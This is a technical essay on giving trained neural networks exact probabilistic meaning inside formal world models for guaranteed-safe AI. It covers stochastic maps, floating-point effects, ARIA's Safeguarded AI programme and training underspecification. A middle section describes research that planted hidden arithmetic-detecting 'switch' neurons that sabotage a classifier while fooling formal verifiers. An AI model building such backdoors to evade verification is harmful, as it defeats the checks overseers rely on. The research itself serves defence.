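# Learned neural networks as components of formal probabilistic world models

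## Formal world models and the place of learned parts

A formal probabilistic world model is a mathematical description of an environment from which one can calculate the probability of each outcome of a given action or output. Engineers and scientists have long written such models by hand. For example, aircraft designers have equations for how a plane responds to its controls, and epidemiologists have simulators of how an infection spreads. "Formal" means that every part of the model has an exact mathematical meaning, so that a person or a proof-checking program can derive claims about the whole from claims about the parts.

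Some parts of a world model are hard to treat this way. Nobody knows how to write equations that turn the pixels of a street photograph into a list of the people in it, but a trained neural network can do this fairly well. Anyone who wants a world model of streets, hospitals or weather will therefore probably want to include neural networks. But a trained network is a large file of numbers with a test score, and neither the numbers nor the score is a statement that a proof could use.

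An automatic braking system might use a detector network to report from camera images whether someone is in the lane ahead, and a hand-written controller to turn that report into a brake command. To predict what the car does next, the engineers might use a learned vehicle simulator, a network trained on recordings of real braking. The manufacturer may want to prove that the car will not hit people, but from the software alone it can only prove statements such as "whenever the detector reports a person, the controller commands full braking". Whether the car then stops in time depends on the tyres, the road and the person, none of which appear in the software.

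Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue more generally that without a world model one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas safety usually depends on how outcomes relate to inputs. Their approach has three parts. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable, for instance that the chance of striking someone in the next ten seconds stays below one in a million. The verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest evidence is a proof covering every input; weaker forms include a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing time grows.

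The usual alternative is testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, from which one may infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This inference is weak, since a car that fails on average once per million miles still has a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of a clean run. More miles would strengthen it, but it would still hold only while road conditions stay the same, and they point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them. In a world model, someone can at least state that possibility explicitly.

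The drawback is that the proof is only as good as the model. If the model leaves out black ice, the proof doesn't cover icy roads. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to allow too many possible outcomes rather than too few. They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for this. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens accordingly. Second, an AI system could reliably carry out intricate dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to model. Third, every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. The third reply seems right. The second is weaker than it appears, because a powerful AI system's predictive model need not be one that people can read or prove anything about.

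### Where learned parts come in

Dalrymple and colleagues rank strategies for building a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: no world model; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a learned generator of probabilistic causal models (models that state which variables influence which, and how strongly), which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models.
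- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law, meaning that they allow every behaviour the physics allows.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

The levels at both ends of the list lack a world model, but for opposite reasons. A Level 5 claim about the car might be that the brake command never exceeds the actuator's rated range. Whether this is true doesn't depend on what happens on the road, but few useful claims are independent of the environment in this way.

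One system can mix levels. The learned vehicle simulator sits at Level 1, while a friction model that tyre engineers have audited would sit at Level 3. For the pedestrian, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism instead of trying to predict behaviour accurately. The model specifies a set of possible behaviours, such as any path at under three metres per second, without ranking them by probability, and the verifier has to check the specification against each one. This keeps the model readable, but if the set is broad enough, any moving car would fail the check.

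Machine learning can also help write models that people then read. Language models can draft probabilistic programs, ordinary programs that include random draws. Networks can learn to sample whole theories in proportion to how well the data support them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations, and that the standard remedy, exact Bayesian inference over all candidate theories, usually requires too much computation.

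### Stochastic maps

To put a detector, a controller and a simulator in one model, one needs a kind of object that all of them can be. The standard choice is the stochastic map, also known as a Markov kernel: a rule that assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. With finitely many inputs and outputs it is just a table. Here is one for the camera and detector together, with invented numbers:

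| Actual scene | Report "person" | Report "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Person in lane | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Lane empty | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Each row sums to 1. A hand-written controller fits the same format, with a table of zeros and ones in which "person" leads to full braking with probability 1 and "clear" leads to coasting with probability 1. When outputs are continuous, such as a stopping distance in metres, each row becomes a probability distribution on the real line.

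The easiest way to think about combining stochastic maps is as a sampling procedure. In sequential composition, one draws an output from the first map, feeds it to the next, and keeps only the final result. To get exact probabilities, one sums over everything that could have happened in between:

P(z | x) = Σ_y f(y | x) · g(z | y)

Suppose that at some fixed speed and distance the simulator gives a braking car a 0.98 chance of stopping before it reaches the person, and a coasting car no chance. With a person in the lane, the car stops in time with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. Of the remaining 0.069, missed detections account for 0.05, and cases where the car brakes but doesn't stop in time account for 0.019.

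In parallel composition, two maps run side by side on separate inputs, each with its own randomness, and their probabilities multiply. If a wheel-speed sensor reads correctly 99 percent of the time, then when a person is in the lane, the detector and the sensor are both right about 94 percent of the time. Multiplying assumes that their errors are independent, but snow can both block the camera's view and make the wheels slip. A model can account for this by taking the weather as an input, copying it, and sending one copy to each map.

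Copying a stochastic map's output is different from copying its input and applying the map to each copy, whereas for an ordinary function the two give the same result. Copying a single report from the detector gives two reports that always agree, so both miss the person with probability 0.05. If the scene is copied first and the detector draws a report independently for each copy, both reports miss the person with probability 0.0025 and they disagree with probability 0.095.

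A world model that treats dependent failures as independent can overstate safety. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components with failure rates of at most 1/n have a combined failure rate of at most 1/n² if their failures are independent. Suppose an engineer runs a detector with a 5 percent miss rate twice on the same photograph, and the network always returns the same answer for the same photograph. The misses come from light, clothing and posture, which both runs share, so the second run misses whatever the first one missed. A model that copies the scene into two separate detector boxes treats the misses as independent and puts the chance of a double miss at 1 in 400, when the true figure is 1 in 20.

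Each row of a table sums to 1, so running a map and discarding its output has the same effect as discarding the input without running the map. A designer can therefore delete a logging component whose output nobody uses without changing the probabilities of anything else.

A string diagram is a drawing of such a combination. Boxes are maps, wires are the values that pass between them, and a wire that forks is a copy. The drawing resembles an engineer's block diagram, and Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) explain in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* that it is also a formal syntax, with rules for which boxes fit together and which drawings count as equal. Once each box has a meaning, the meaning of the whole follows from how the boxes connect. They show why the diagrams help with an example similar to the detector one. Ordinary algebra writes f(g(x), g(x), y) whether one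 computes g(x) once and copies the result or copies x and computes g twice, but the two procedures have different diagrams. Piedeleu and Zanasi are concerned with the extra computation of running g twice, but if g is random, the choice of procedure can also change the answer.

A Markov category is the algebra behind these drawings. It consists of types of value and maps between them, with sequential and parallel composition, copying and discarding, subject to a short list of laws. One law says that copying a value and discarding one of the copies changes nothing, and another is the rule about discarding outputs given above. Finite probability tables form a Markov category, and so do stochastic maps on continuous spaces. A theorem proved from these laws alone holds in every Markov category. It also holds for a diagram with a neural network in one of the boxes, provided the network is a stochastic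 map whose input and output types match the wires, whether or not its probabilities match what happens on the road.

### Three distances

A learned component almost never exactly matches what it stands for, so we can only make claims about how close it is. Three measures of closeness between distributions come up often, and two coins are enough to show how they differ. Coin P lands heads with probability 0.5 and coin Q with probability 0.6.

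Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Here the event is "heads" (or "tails") and the distance is 0.1. This is the most useful of the three for a safety claim, because replacing one distribution with the other changes the probability of any event by at most that amount. It is also demanding, because if the specification allows a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, distances of 0.1 and even 0.001 are too large to be useful.

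KL divergence is the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities, with the expectation taken under the first distribution:

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. Swapping the roles of the coins gives 0.0201, which is almost the same, but the two directions can differ greatly in other cases. The divergence is infinite whenever Q assigns zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under P. The divergence can also be read as a rate of evidence. If the fair coin is in use, each toss favours P over Q by 0.0204 nats on average, so it takes roughly 150 tosses to reach odds of 20 to 1.

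The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Turning P into Q means moving 0.1 of the probability from tails to heads. If the outcomes are the numbers 0 and 1, the distance is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If they are 0 and 10, it is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Total variation and KL are the same in both cases because they don't depend on the distance between outcomes.

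This difference is large for the car. If one simulator predicts a stop after exactly 30.0 metres and another after exactly 30.1, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, and their KL divergence is infinite, although most engineers would call the predictions nearly the same. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 metres, which better reflects how close the predictions are. But if a person is standing 30.05 metres away, one simulator predicts a safe stop and the other a collision. A small Wasserstein distance protects claims about average position and claims that leave a margin, but not claims that depend on an exact threshold.

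### ARIA's commission

The case for giving learned models an exact meaning predates the three-part scheme. In *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (2023), davidad (David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper) and Lynch complained that the best models of complex systems often have no definition apart from their own code, especially where machine learning is involved. This makes it very hard to reason about how the models behave on untried inputs. They wanted every model to have a well-defined semantics, so that people could rigorously compare fast approximations with it even if solving the full model was infeasible.

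Dalrymple took this programme to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered up to £3.5 million in the first year for theoretical work on a syntax and formal semantics for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. ARIA wanted the theory to allow world models that contain language models and diffusion-style generators, to express that one model is a sound abstraction of another or lies within a bounded distance of it, and to handle a network of 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box. ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards. By August 2026 the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, listed 22 theory projects, seven of them closed.

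The programme also planned to spend £18 million on machine learning, mainly to build AI systems that could use the new tools. ARIA cancelled this part in late 2025 and moved the money to tooling, while the theory work continued. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the needed skills anyway. Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, and the programme has turned towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes eight new projects, worth £22 million, on proofs for production software and hardware. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, such as braking systems.

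In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann calls the inclusion of neural networks "less a semantic challenge than a practical one", on the grounds that a network is a continuous function and the planned framework already accommodates continuous functions. This argument is nearly sufficient for a neural controller, which turns a reading into a command. A detector or simulator inside the world model needs more than continuity, because the detector has to give probabilities for what is on the road and the simulator has to give probabilities for where the car will stop.

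## What must be fixed before a trained network is a stochastic map

Cornish (2024), in *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories*, makes a network return a distribution by giving it a second, random input U. If f is the network and x its ordinary input, the stochastic map k sends x to the distribution of f(x, U):

k(B | x) = P( f(x, U) ∈ B ), for each set B of possible outputs.

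Suppose a simulator computes a stopping distance of 30 + 2U metres at some speed, where U is drawn from the standard normal distribution. The stochastic map then sends that speed to a normal distribution with mean 30 metres and standard deviation 2 metres. A network without a random input also fits the definition, just as the hand-written controller did. The definition also requires k(B | x) to vary regularly enough with x to be integrated. Continuity is enough, and as Cornish notes, the networks people use are almost always continuous.

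The construction discards some information. A simulator that computes 30 − 2U has the same stochastic map as one that computes 30 + 2U, although the two give different distances for any particular U. This doesn't affect a single call, but it can matter when two calls share their noise.

### What f(x, U) leaves open

The notation f(x, U) omits many engineering details. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, wanted customers to be able to check that a provider had run the language model it advertised, so they had to define "the model". Their specification lists the architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. A component of a world model also needs definite input and output spaces and a description of any state kept between calls. If any of these is missing, f could be any of a family of maps.

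**Weights.** A model's name does not determine its weights or its behaviour. Two training runs give two sets of weights, and even a finished model can change in deployment. Providers often quantise a model, storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory. Karvonen and colleagues built a test that could tell a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 output tokens (words or pieces of words). They also cite an evaluation of companies serving the language model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' use of software tools was only 61 to 72 percent similar to that of a reference implementation.

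**Input and output spaces.** A detector receives an array of numbers, which other code produces from the photograph. If the network learned from brightness values between 0 and 1 and the car supplies values between 0 and 255, the map from photographs to reports changes. The map also depends on the cut-off applied to the output. A score of 0.4 becomes "person" with a cut-off of 0.3 and "clear" with a cut-off of 0.5. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, therefore treat the component as three functions in sequence: an encoder, the network and a decoder. A proof about the network alone can cover meaningless inputs. For example, if the code represents a yes/no input as 0 or 1, a verifier that allows every value in between will also consider 0.97, which represents neither yes nor no.

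The distribution of the noise source must be fixed. If U in the stopping-distance example is standard normal, the car has about a 2.3 percent chance of needing more than 34 metres. If U is instead uniform between −1 and 1, the car never needs more than 32 metres.

**Sampling settings.** A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a sampler uses the scores to choose one. A common method, the Gumbel-max trick, adds random noise to each score, scaled by a temperature T, and picks the token with the largest total. Each token's probability is then proportional to exp(score/T). If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the sampler always picks the first (greedy decoding).

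Another setting, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely options whose total probability reaches p. Suppose a pedestrian simulator gives 0.90 to staying on the pavement, 0.08 to stopping at the kerb and 0.02 to stepping into the road. With top-p at 0.95, the first two options reach 0.98, so the simulated pedestrian never steps into the road. A designer might choose this setting because the output looks more realistic, and so remove the event that the safety case is about. Sampler bugs can do similar damage. Karvonen and colleagues describe one at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The sampler systematically failed to choose the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

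Diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it in steps, have a further setting, the number of steps. In a toy case, the true stopping distances have a standard deviation of 1 metre and the network has learned to remove noise perfectly. The simplest deterministic sampler, taking equal steps down from a noise level of 3 metres, produces distances with a standard deviation of 0.32 metres in one step and 0.66 metres in three, and approaches 1 metre only as the number of steps grows. With few steps, the simulator therefore underestimates how often the car needs an unusually long distance to stop, even though the network's weights are perfect.

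**Hidden memory.** A detector might average its scores over the last two frames and report "person" when the average exceeds 0.5. If the current frame scores 0.9, the detector reports "person" when the previous frame also scored 0.9 and "clear" when the previous frame scored 0. The report is therefore not a function of the current frame alone, and it has no distribution given only that frame unless someone supplies a distribution over previous frames. The usual repair is to draw the memory as a wire in the diagram. The component then takes a frame and a state and returns a report and a new state, which becomes an input to the next call.

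Some hidden inputs come from outside the component. Mixture-of-experts language models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, each with limited capacity. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a token's route can therefore depend on what other users' requests the server is processing at the same time.

### One output copied, or two calls

Suppose a weather network draws "rain" or "dry" with equal probability for an ambiguous sky, and two other components use its output. The controller drives slowly in rain and fast otherwise, and the vehicle simulator makes the road slippery in rain. The engineer can call the network once and copy the output to both, or call it twice with independent noise.

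| Weather for controller, weather for simulator | One output copied | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| rain, rain | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| rain, dry | 0 | 0.25 |
| dry, rain | 0 | 0.25 |
| dry, dry | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the car fails to stop only when it is going fast on a slippery road, the first diagram gives a failure probability of zero. The second gives one in four, because it includes worlds in which it rains on the tyres but not on the windscreen. Treating the draws as independent makes the car look more dangerous here, whereas in the earlier example of two redundant detectors it made the car look safer than it was. Neither choice is always cautious, so the modeller has to know which process the diagram represents.

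Cornish uses the same comparison to define determinism. A map is deterministic if, for independent draws Y and Y′ given the same input, the pair (Y, Y) has the same distribution as the pair (Y, Y′). In other words, calling the map twice gives the same joint distribution as calling it once and copying the output. The weather network is not deterministic by this definition.

This is easy to get wrong in code. If a program resets its random seed before every call, two calls with the same sky return the same weather, so the program implements the copying diagram even though the code contains two calls. If the two calls have different inputs but share their noise, the result matches neither column of the table. Suppose the network outputs rain whenever U, uniform between 0 and 1, is below the chance of rain, and the chances in two neighbouring towns are 0.3 and 0.5. With a shared U, it rains in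 both towns with probability 0.3; with separate draws, the probability is 0.15. The stochastic map k doesn't determine which is right, because it no longer contains U. A modeller who wants shared noise has to draw U as a separate wire that feeds two copies of the deterministic box f.

### What a diagram and its implementation assert

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, separate a model into a structure and an implementation. The structure consists of string diagrams and any equations that their boxes have to satisfy. The implementation assigns a mathematical object to each wire and a process to each box. For neural networks, each wire gets a dimension (the length of the vector it carries) and each box gets a network. The assignment has to respect composition, so if ⟦f⟧ is the process assigned to box f, then

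⟦g ∘ f⟧ = ⟦g⟧ ∘ ⟦f⟧,

and similarly for boxes side by side. Mathematicians call such an assignment a functor. The same diagram can have one implementation in deterministic functions and another in stochastic maps.

This settles what the model means and how its parts connect, but doesn't make it accurate. A detector that reported "clear" for most people in the lane would be an equally valid implementation of the same box. Drawing a network as a diagram doesn't make it understandable either. Tull and colleagues treat interpretation as a separate, usually partial, assignment of human concepts to wires and boxes, and observe that the internal parts of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) typically have no such concepts assigned. But a definite meaning does allow precise claims about the network. For example, "this detector is within total variation distance 0.01 of the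 reference model" is true or false only once the detector is a single stochastic map.

The choice of implementation also determines which programs count as the same. Over the real numbers, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) define the same function, so nobody needs to record which one a network computes, but on a computer they can give different answers.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers usually store a neural network's numbers in floating-point form, as a limited number of significant binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant digits. Just above 2²⁴, it can represent only every second whole number, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in this format therefore gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first or using the 64-bit format gives 1.

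Most individual errors are far smaller than this. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding to nearest normally changes a result by at most about six parts in a hundred million. But even errors of that size can break properties that hold over the real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function x/(|x| + 1) that some networks apply to their intermediate values. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

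A network layer adds up hundreds or thousands of products, so the order of addition matters, but the file that contains the network usually doesn't specify it. Cordeiro and colleagues note this omission in ONNX, the standard format for exchanging trained networks. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum among many parallel units. The software may switch algorithms depending on the workload, or merge two layers to save time. Different mathematical libraries also round functions such as the exponential differently.

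Batch size matters for the same reason. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times through the language model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different texts, even though they used greedy decoding, which is supposed to involve no randomness.

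A tiny rounding error can have this effect because greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. When two scores are nearly tied, rounding can determine which token is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice. Sampling at a moderate temperature makes the output probabilities less sensitive to rounding, although a particular run can still change. If rounding moves every score by at most 0.001, then at temperature 1 the probability of any event about the next token changes by at most 0.0005. This bound is inversely proportional to the temperature, so it becomes useless as the temperature approaches zero. Turning off the sampler's randomness is not enough to make a component well defined, because greedy decoding is the setting most sensitive to random variation in the hardware.

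One could add the server's workload to the model as an input, but then the model has to predict the workload. One could instead treat the workload as noise, but that requires knowing its distribution, which an outside modeller is unlikely to have. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, avoid both problems by defining a deployed network's output as the set of all results that have a positive probability in a given environment. The environment includes the number format, hardware, software and possible orders of operation. A proof then has to cover every result in the set, as it would have to cover every path of a pedestrian if the model listed the possible paths without assigning them probabilities.

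### Certificates that fail in deployment

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in some region, such as that no small change to an image alters its label. A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, but this depends on which version of the network is meant. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its certificates hold for the network in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the network that someone actually runs.

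Verifiers that account for rounding usually account only for their own. In interval arithmetic, the verifier replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds them outwards after each step, so that the exact answer always lies between them. Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds also contain the floating-point answer if the deployed network adds in the same order and format as the verifier, but they may not if the order differs. For example, in 32-bit arithmetic with ω = 2²⁴, a verifier that computes (1 + 1) + ω gets ω + 2 without rounding, so both bounds equal ω + 2. A machine that computes (ω + 1) + 1 gets ω, which is outside the bounds. Szász and colleagues also show that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably find the lowest possible result. They conjecture that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is likely to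 exist.

They then exploited the gap by adding a hidden switch to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The switch is a neuron whose output depends only on the arithmetic. The simplest version computes ω + 1 − ω to detect the number format. Three others, Order1 to Order3, detect the order of addition. Order3 sums 512 ones, then ω, then −ω, which gives 512 when added from left to right but 0 if ω is added first. When the switch detects its target environment, the network misclassifies nearly every image.

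The switches worked in ordinary software. One network got 98.11 percent of test images right in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic, and another did the reverse. The accuracy of the Order1 network depended on the software library (PyTorch or Flux), on the processor, and on how many images it handled at a time:

| Images per batch | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
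|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images, and counted a configuration as sound on a network only if it certified none of the images. All ten passed on Order1. Six failed on Order2, and all ten failed on Order3 and on the switch that detects number format.

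The Order3 result is the weakest evidence of these, because that network behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried, so the verifiers missed only a possible misbehavior. The researchers argue that a verifier should cover it anyway, since it is very hard to list the orders that a complex system might use. The format switch and Order2 are stronger evidence, because both networks misbehaved in an ordinary environment.

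These networks were sabotaged, and rounding is much less likely to cause problems in a normally trained one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a formally verified verifier that does its own calculations exactly. On three normally trained image classifiers, he found pairs of inputs that contradicted a certificate, but only when the certificate covered changes of between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to be of interest. At the sizes people normally certify, he found none among real test images. He then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to each value in one layer and subtracting the effect in the next. Over the real numbers this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images,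 but for 24 of those Murray found a change within the certified size that altered the label. For a world model, rounding seems to be a problem mainly when the component comes from someone the user doesn't trust, or when a decision depends on a near tie.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make the arithmetic repeatable. GPU programmers call a routine for a step such as matrix multiplication a kernel (unrelated to Markov kernels). *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of its position in the batch and what else the batch contains. Programmers achieve this by splitting and adding up the sums in the same way for every batch size, which means giving up the fastest method for each size. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput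 fell by 56 percent. *CoRun* proposes reducing this slowdown by padding each batch to a standard shape, so that most of the fast kernels already give repeatable results.

Repeatability gives the component one definite meaning, but only on one kind of device with one version of the software. It doesn't bring the output any closer to that of the real-number function a verifier may have analysed. A verifier can benefit from repeatability only by using the same order of operations and number format.

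A second remedy is to accept small differences and bound them. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a provider ran the right model by testing whether each operation's output is within a tolerance. It uses both a worst-case bound derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and a threshold measured on several types of GPU. For transformers, the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. Up to 2.4 percent of deliberate attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded against the worst-case bounds alone, but none succeeded against the measured thresholds. The system added 0.3 percent to that model's response time, though challenging a result requires running the model again. The measured thresholds are calibrated rather than proven, so differences on a new type of GPU could exceed them. This kind of check also covers only inputs that someone has run.

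Murray uses tolerances to obtain a guarantee for a whole region of inputs. The original verifier certifies an image if the winning label's lead over each rival, m, is larger than Lε, where ε is the size of the permitted change and L is a bound on how fast the lead can shrink. The new check requires

m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where m is now the lead in the floating-point output, E₁ bounds the rounding error at the image itself and E₂ bounds it everywhere within ε. The mathematical bound holds for any order of addition within a dot product, though the machine-checked proof covers only one. The new check rejected every false certificate Murray had found. The price is that it also rejects some good ones. The share of digit images certified fell only from 95.74 to 95.50 percent, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12 to 18.90 percent. Measurements from a 64-bit run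 of the same network brought that back up to 32.95 percent. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing at all. It also applies only to fairly simple networks, whose activation functions involve no rounding.

The most direct approach is to verify the program that runs, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs that contained pieces of neural networks or whole networks, and for which the correct verdicts were known. On average the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 percent, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The largest network in the benchmark had 170,000 parameters, while ARIA's call for proposals asked for theory that could handle networks with 100 million. Tools are improving, but they cannot yet verify any network that could identify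 what is in a street scene.

Engineers can also avoid part of the problem by converting the network to integer arithmetic, in which the order of addition makes no difference as long as no sum overflows. Cordeiro and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, because verifiers for such networks need different methods from the mainstream ones. The converted network is a different stochastic map, so engineers have to repeat any accuracy tests they ran on the original.

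## Training randomness and underspecification

Once engineers have fixed the arithmetic, sampling settings and other details, a file of weights determines one stochastic map. But the training that produces the file is random. It usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Running the same code on the same data with another seed can produce a different detector.

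This makes it easy to confuse three objects. The trained network is the stochastic map k_θ, where θ is one particular set of weights. The training procedure is a different stochastic map, T, which takes a dataset D and returns a random θ. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, describes training this way, counting everything except the seed as part of the procedure. The average network is what one gets by drawing new weights for every input and running the network with them:

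k̄(B | x) = Σ_θ T(θ | D) · k_θ(B | x)

A proof can be about the trained network, the training procedure or the average network, and it proves something different in each case. For the trained network, the claim might be that this detector reports a person for every image in some region. For the training procedure, it might be that 99 percent of training runs give a detector with that property. Unless the property holds for all possible weights, for instance because the last layer clips the output to a fixed range, proving this would usually mean analysing the whole of training, so in practice engineers can only estimate the percentage by training many times. For the average network, the claim might be that the miss rate is at most 5 percent. This could be true even if half of the detectors miss nobody and the other half miss 10 percent of people, so it does not guarantee that the one detector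 installed in a car misses at most 5 percent.

### One draw or ten

Suppose training is equally likely to produce either of two driving models. Model A never fails. Model B fails with probability 0.2 at each step, independently of the other steps. If the engineers train once and keep the result, the probability of at least one failure in ten steps is

½ · 0 + ½ · (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.45.

If they draw a new model at every step, each step fails with probability 0.1, and the total is

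1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

In a string diagram, the first calculation has one wire of weights, copied ten times. The second has ten separate wires. (The drawing leaves out the wires that carry the car's state from one step to the next.)

```
One draw, copied               Separate draws

T ──θ──●──── step 1            T ──θ1─── step 1
       ├──── step 2            T ──θ2─── step 2
       ⋮                       ⋮
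       └──── step 10           T ──θ10── step 10
```

A car with frozen weights matches the drawing on the left. Putting the average network into a ten-step world model produces the drawing on the right. The average network gives the correct probability for one step but not for ten, because it loses the information that all ten steps use the same weights.

Here the mistake makes the car look more dangerous than it is. As with the weather network, it can also go the other way:

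| Event | One draw, copied | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in ten steps | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Two cars both fail on their first step | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Failure on step 11, after ten steps without one | 0.019 | 0.1 |

A manufacturer that puts the same weights in every car should therefore expect failures to cluster. The true chance that a given car fails within ten steps is either 0 or 0.89. The 0.45 figure only reflects the engineers' ignorance about which model they have.

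### Models that pass the same test

Models A and B could have the same test score if the test contains no situation in which B fails. This problem is called underspecification, a term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data (data from the same source as the training data but not used in training) but behave differently elsewhere.

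One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples doesn't use a neural network. In a standard epidemic model, infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For instance, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives the same early growth as β = 0.7 with D = 2. But if nobody intervenes, about 30 percent of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 5 percent in the second. When they fitted such a model to simulated early data, the equations were exactly right, but the forecast still depended on the arbitrary value of D at which the fitting started, and predicted peaks could differ by orders of magnitude.

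Their basic experiment with neural networks was to train the same model several times, changing only the seed. They checked that the copies scored alike on held-out data, then stress-tested them on behaviour that matters for the application. Fifty image classifiers labelled on average 75.9 percent of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its pixelated score. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. With language models that rate how similar two sentences are, the seed affected how closely the ratings followed gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation with actual employment statistics ranged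 from 0.3 to 0.7, while all the models did about equally well on the ordinary task.

D'Amour and colleagues concluded that models a team would regard as interchangeable can behave very differently in deployment. A misleading dataset is a separate problem, because it should give every copy of the model the same defect. The evidence for their conclusion is good, but it comes from stress tests rather than models in actual use, and some of the effects were small. For example, the standard deviation across models on photographs of household objects in unusual positions was only about twice that on ordinary images. However, the experiments mostly varied only the random seed. Real teams also make arbitrary choices about things such as learning rates and batch sizes, so the full range of possible models is probably wider.

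### How much a new seed changes

Much of the variation in ordinary test scores seems to be harmless because it is specific to the test set. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier with different random seeds. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and some pairs differed by more than a point. But the copies that did best on one half of the test images did hardly any better than average on the other half. Jordan estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the standard deviation would be only about 0.03 points.

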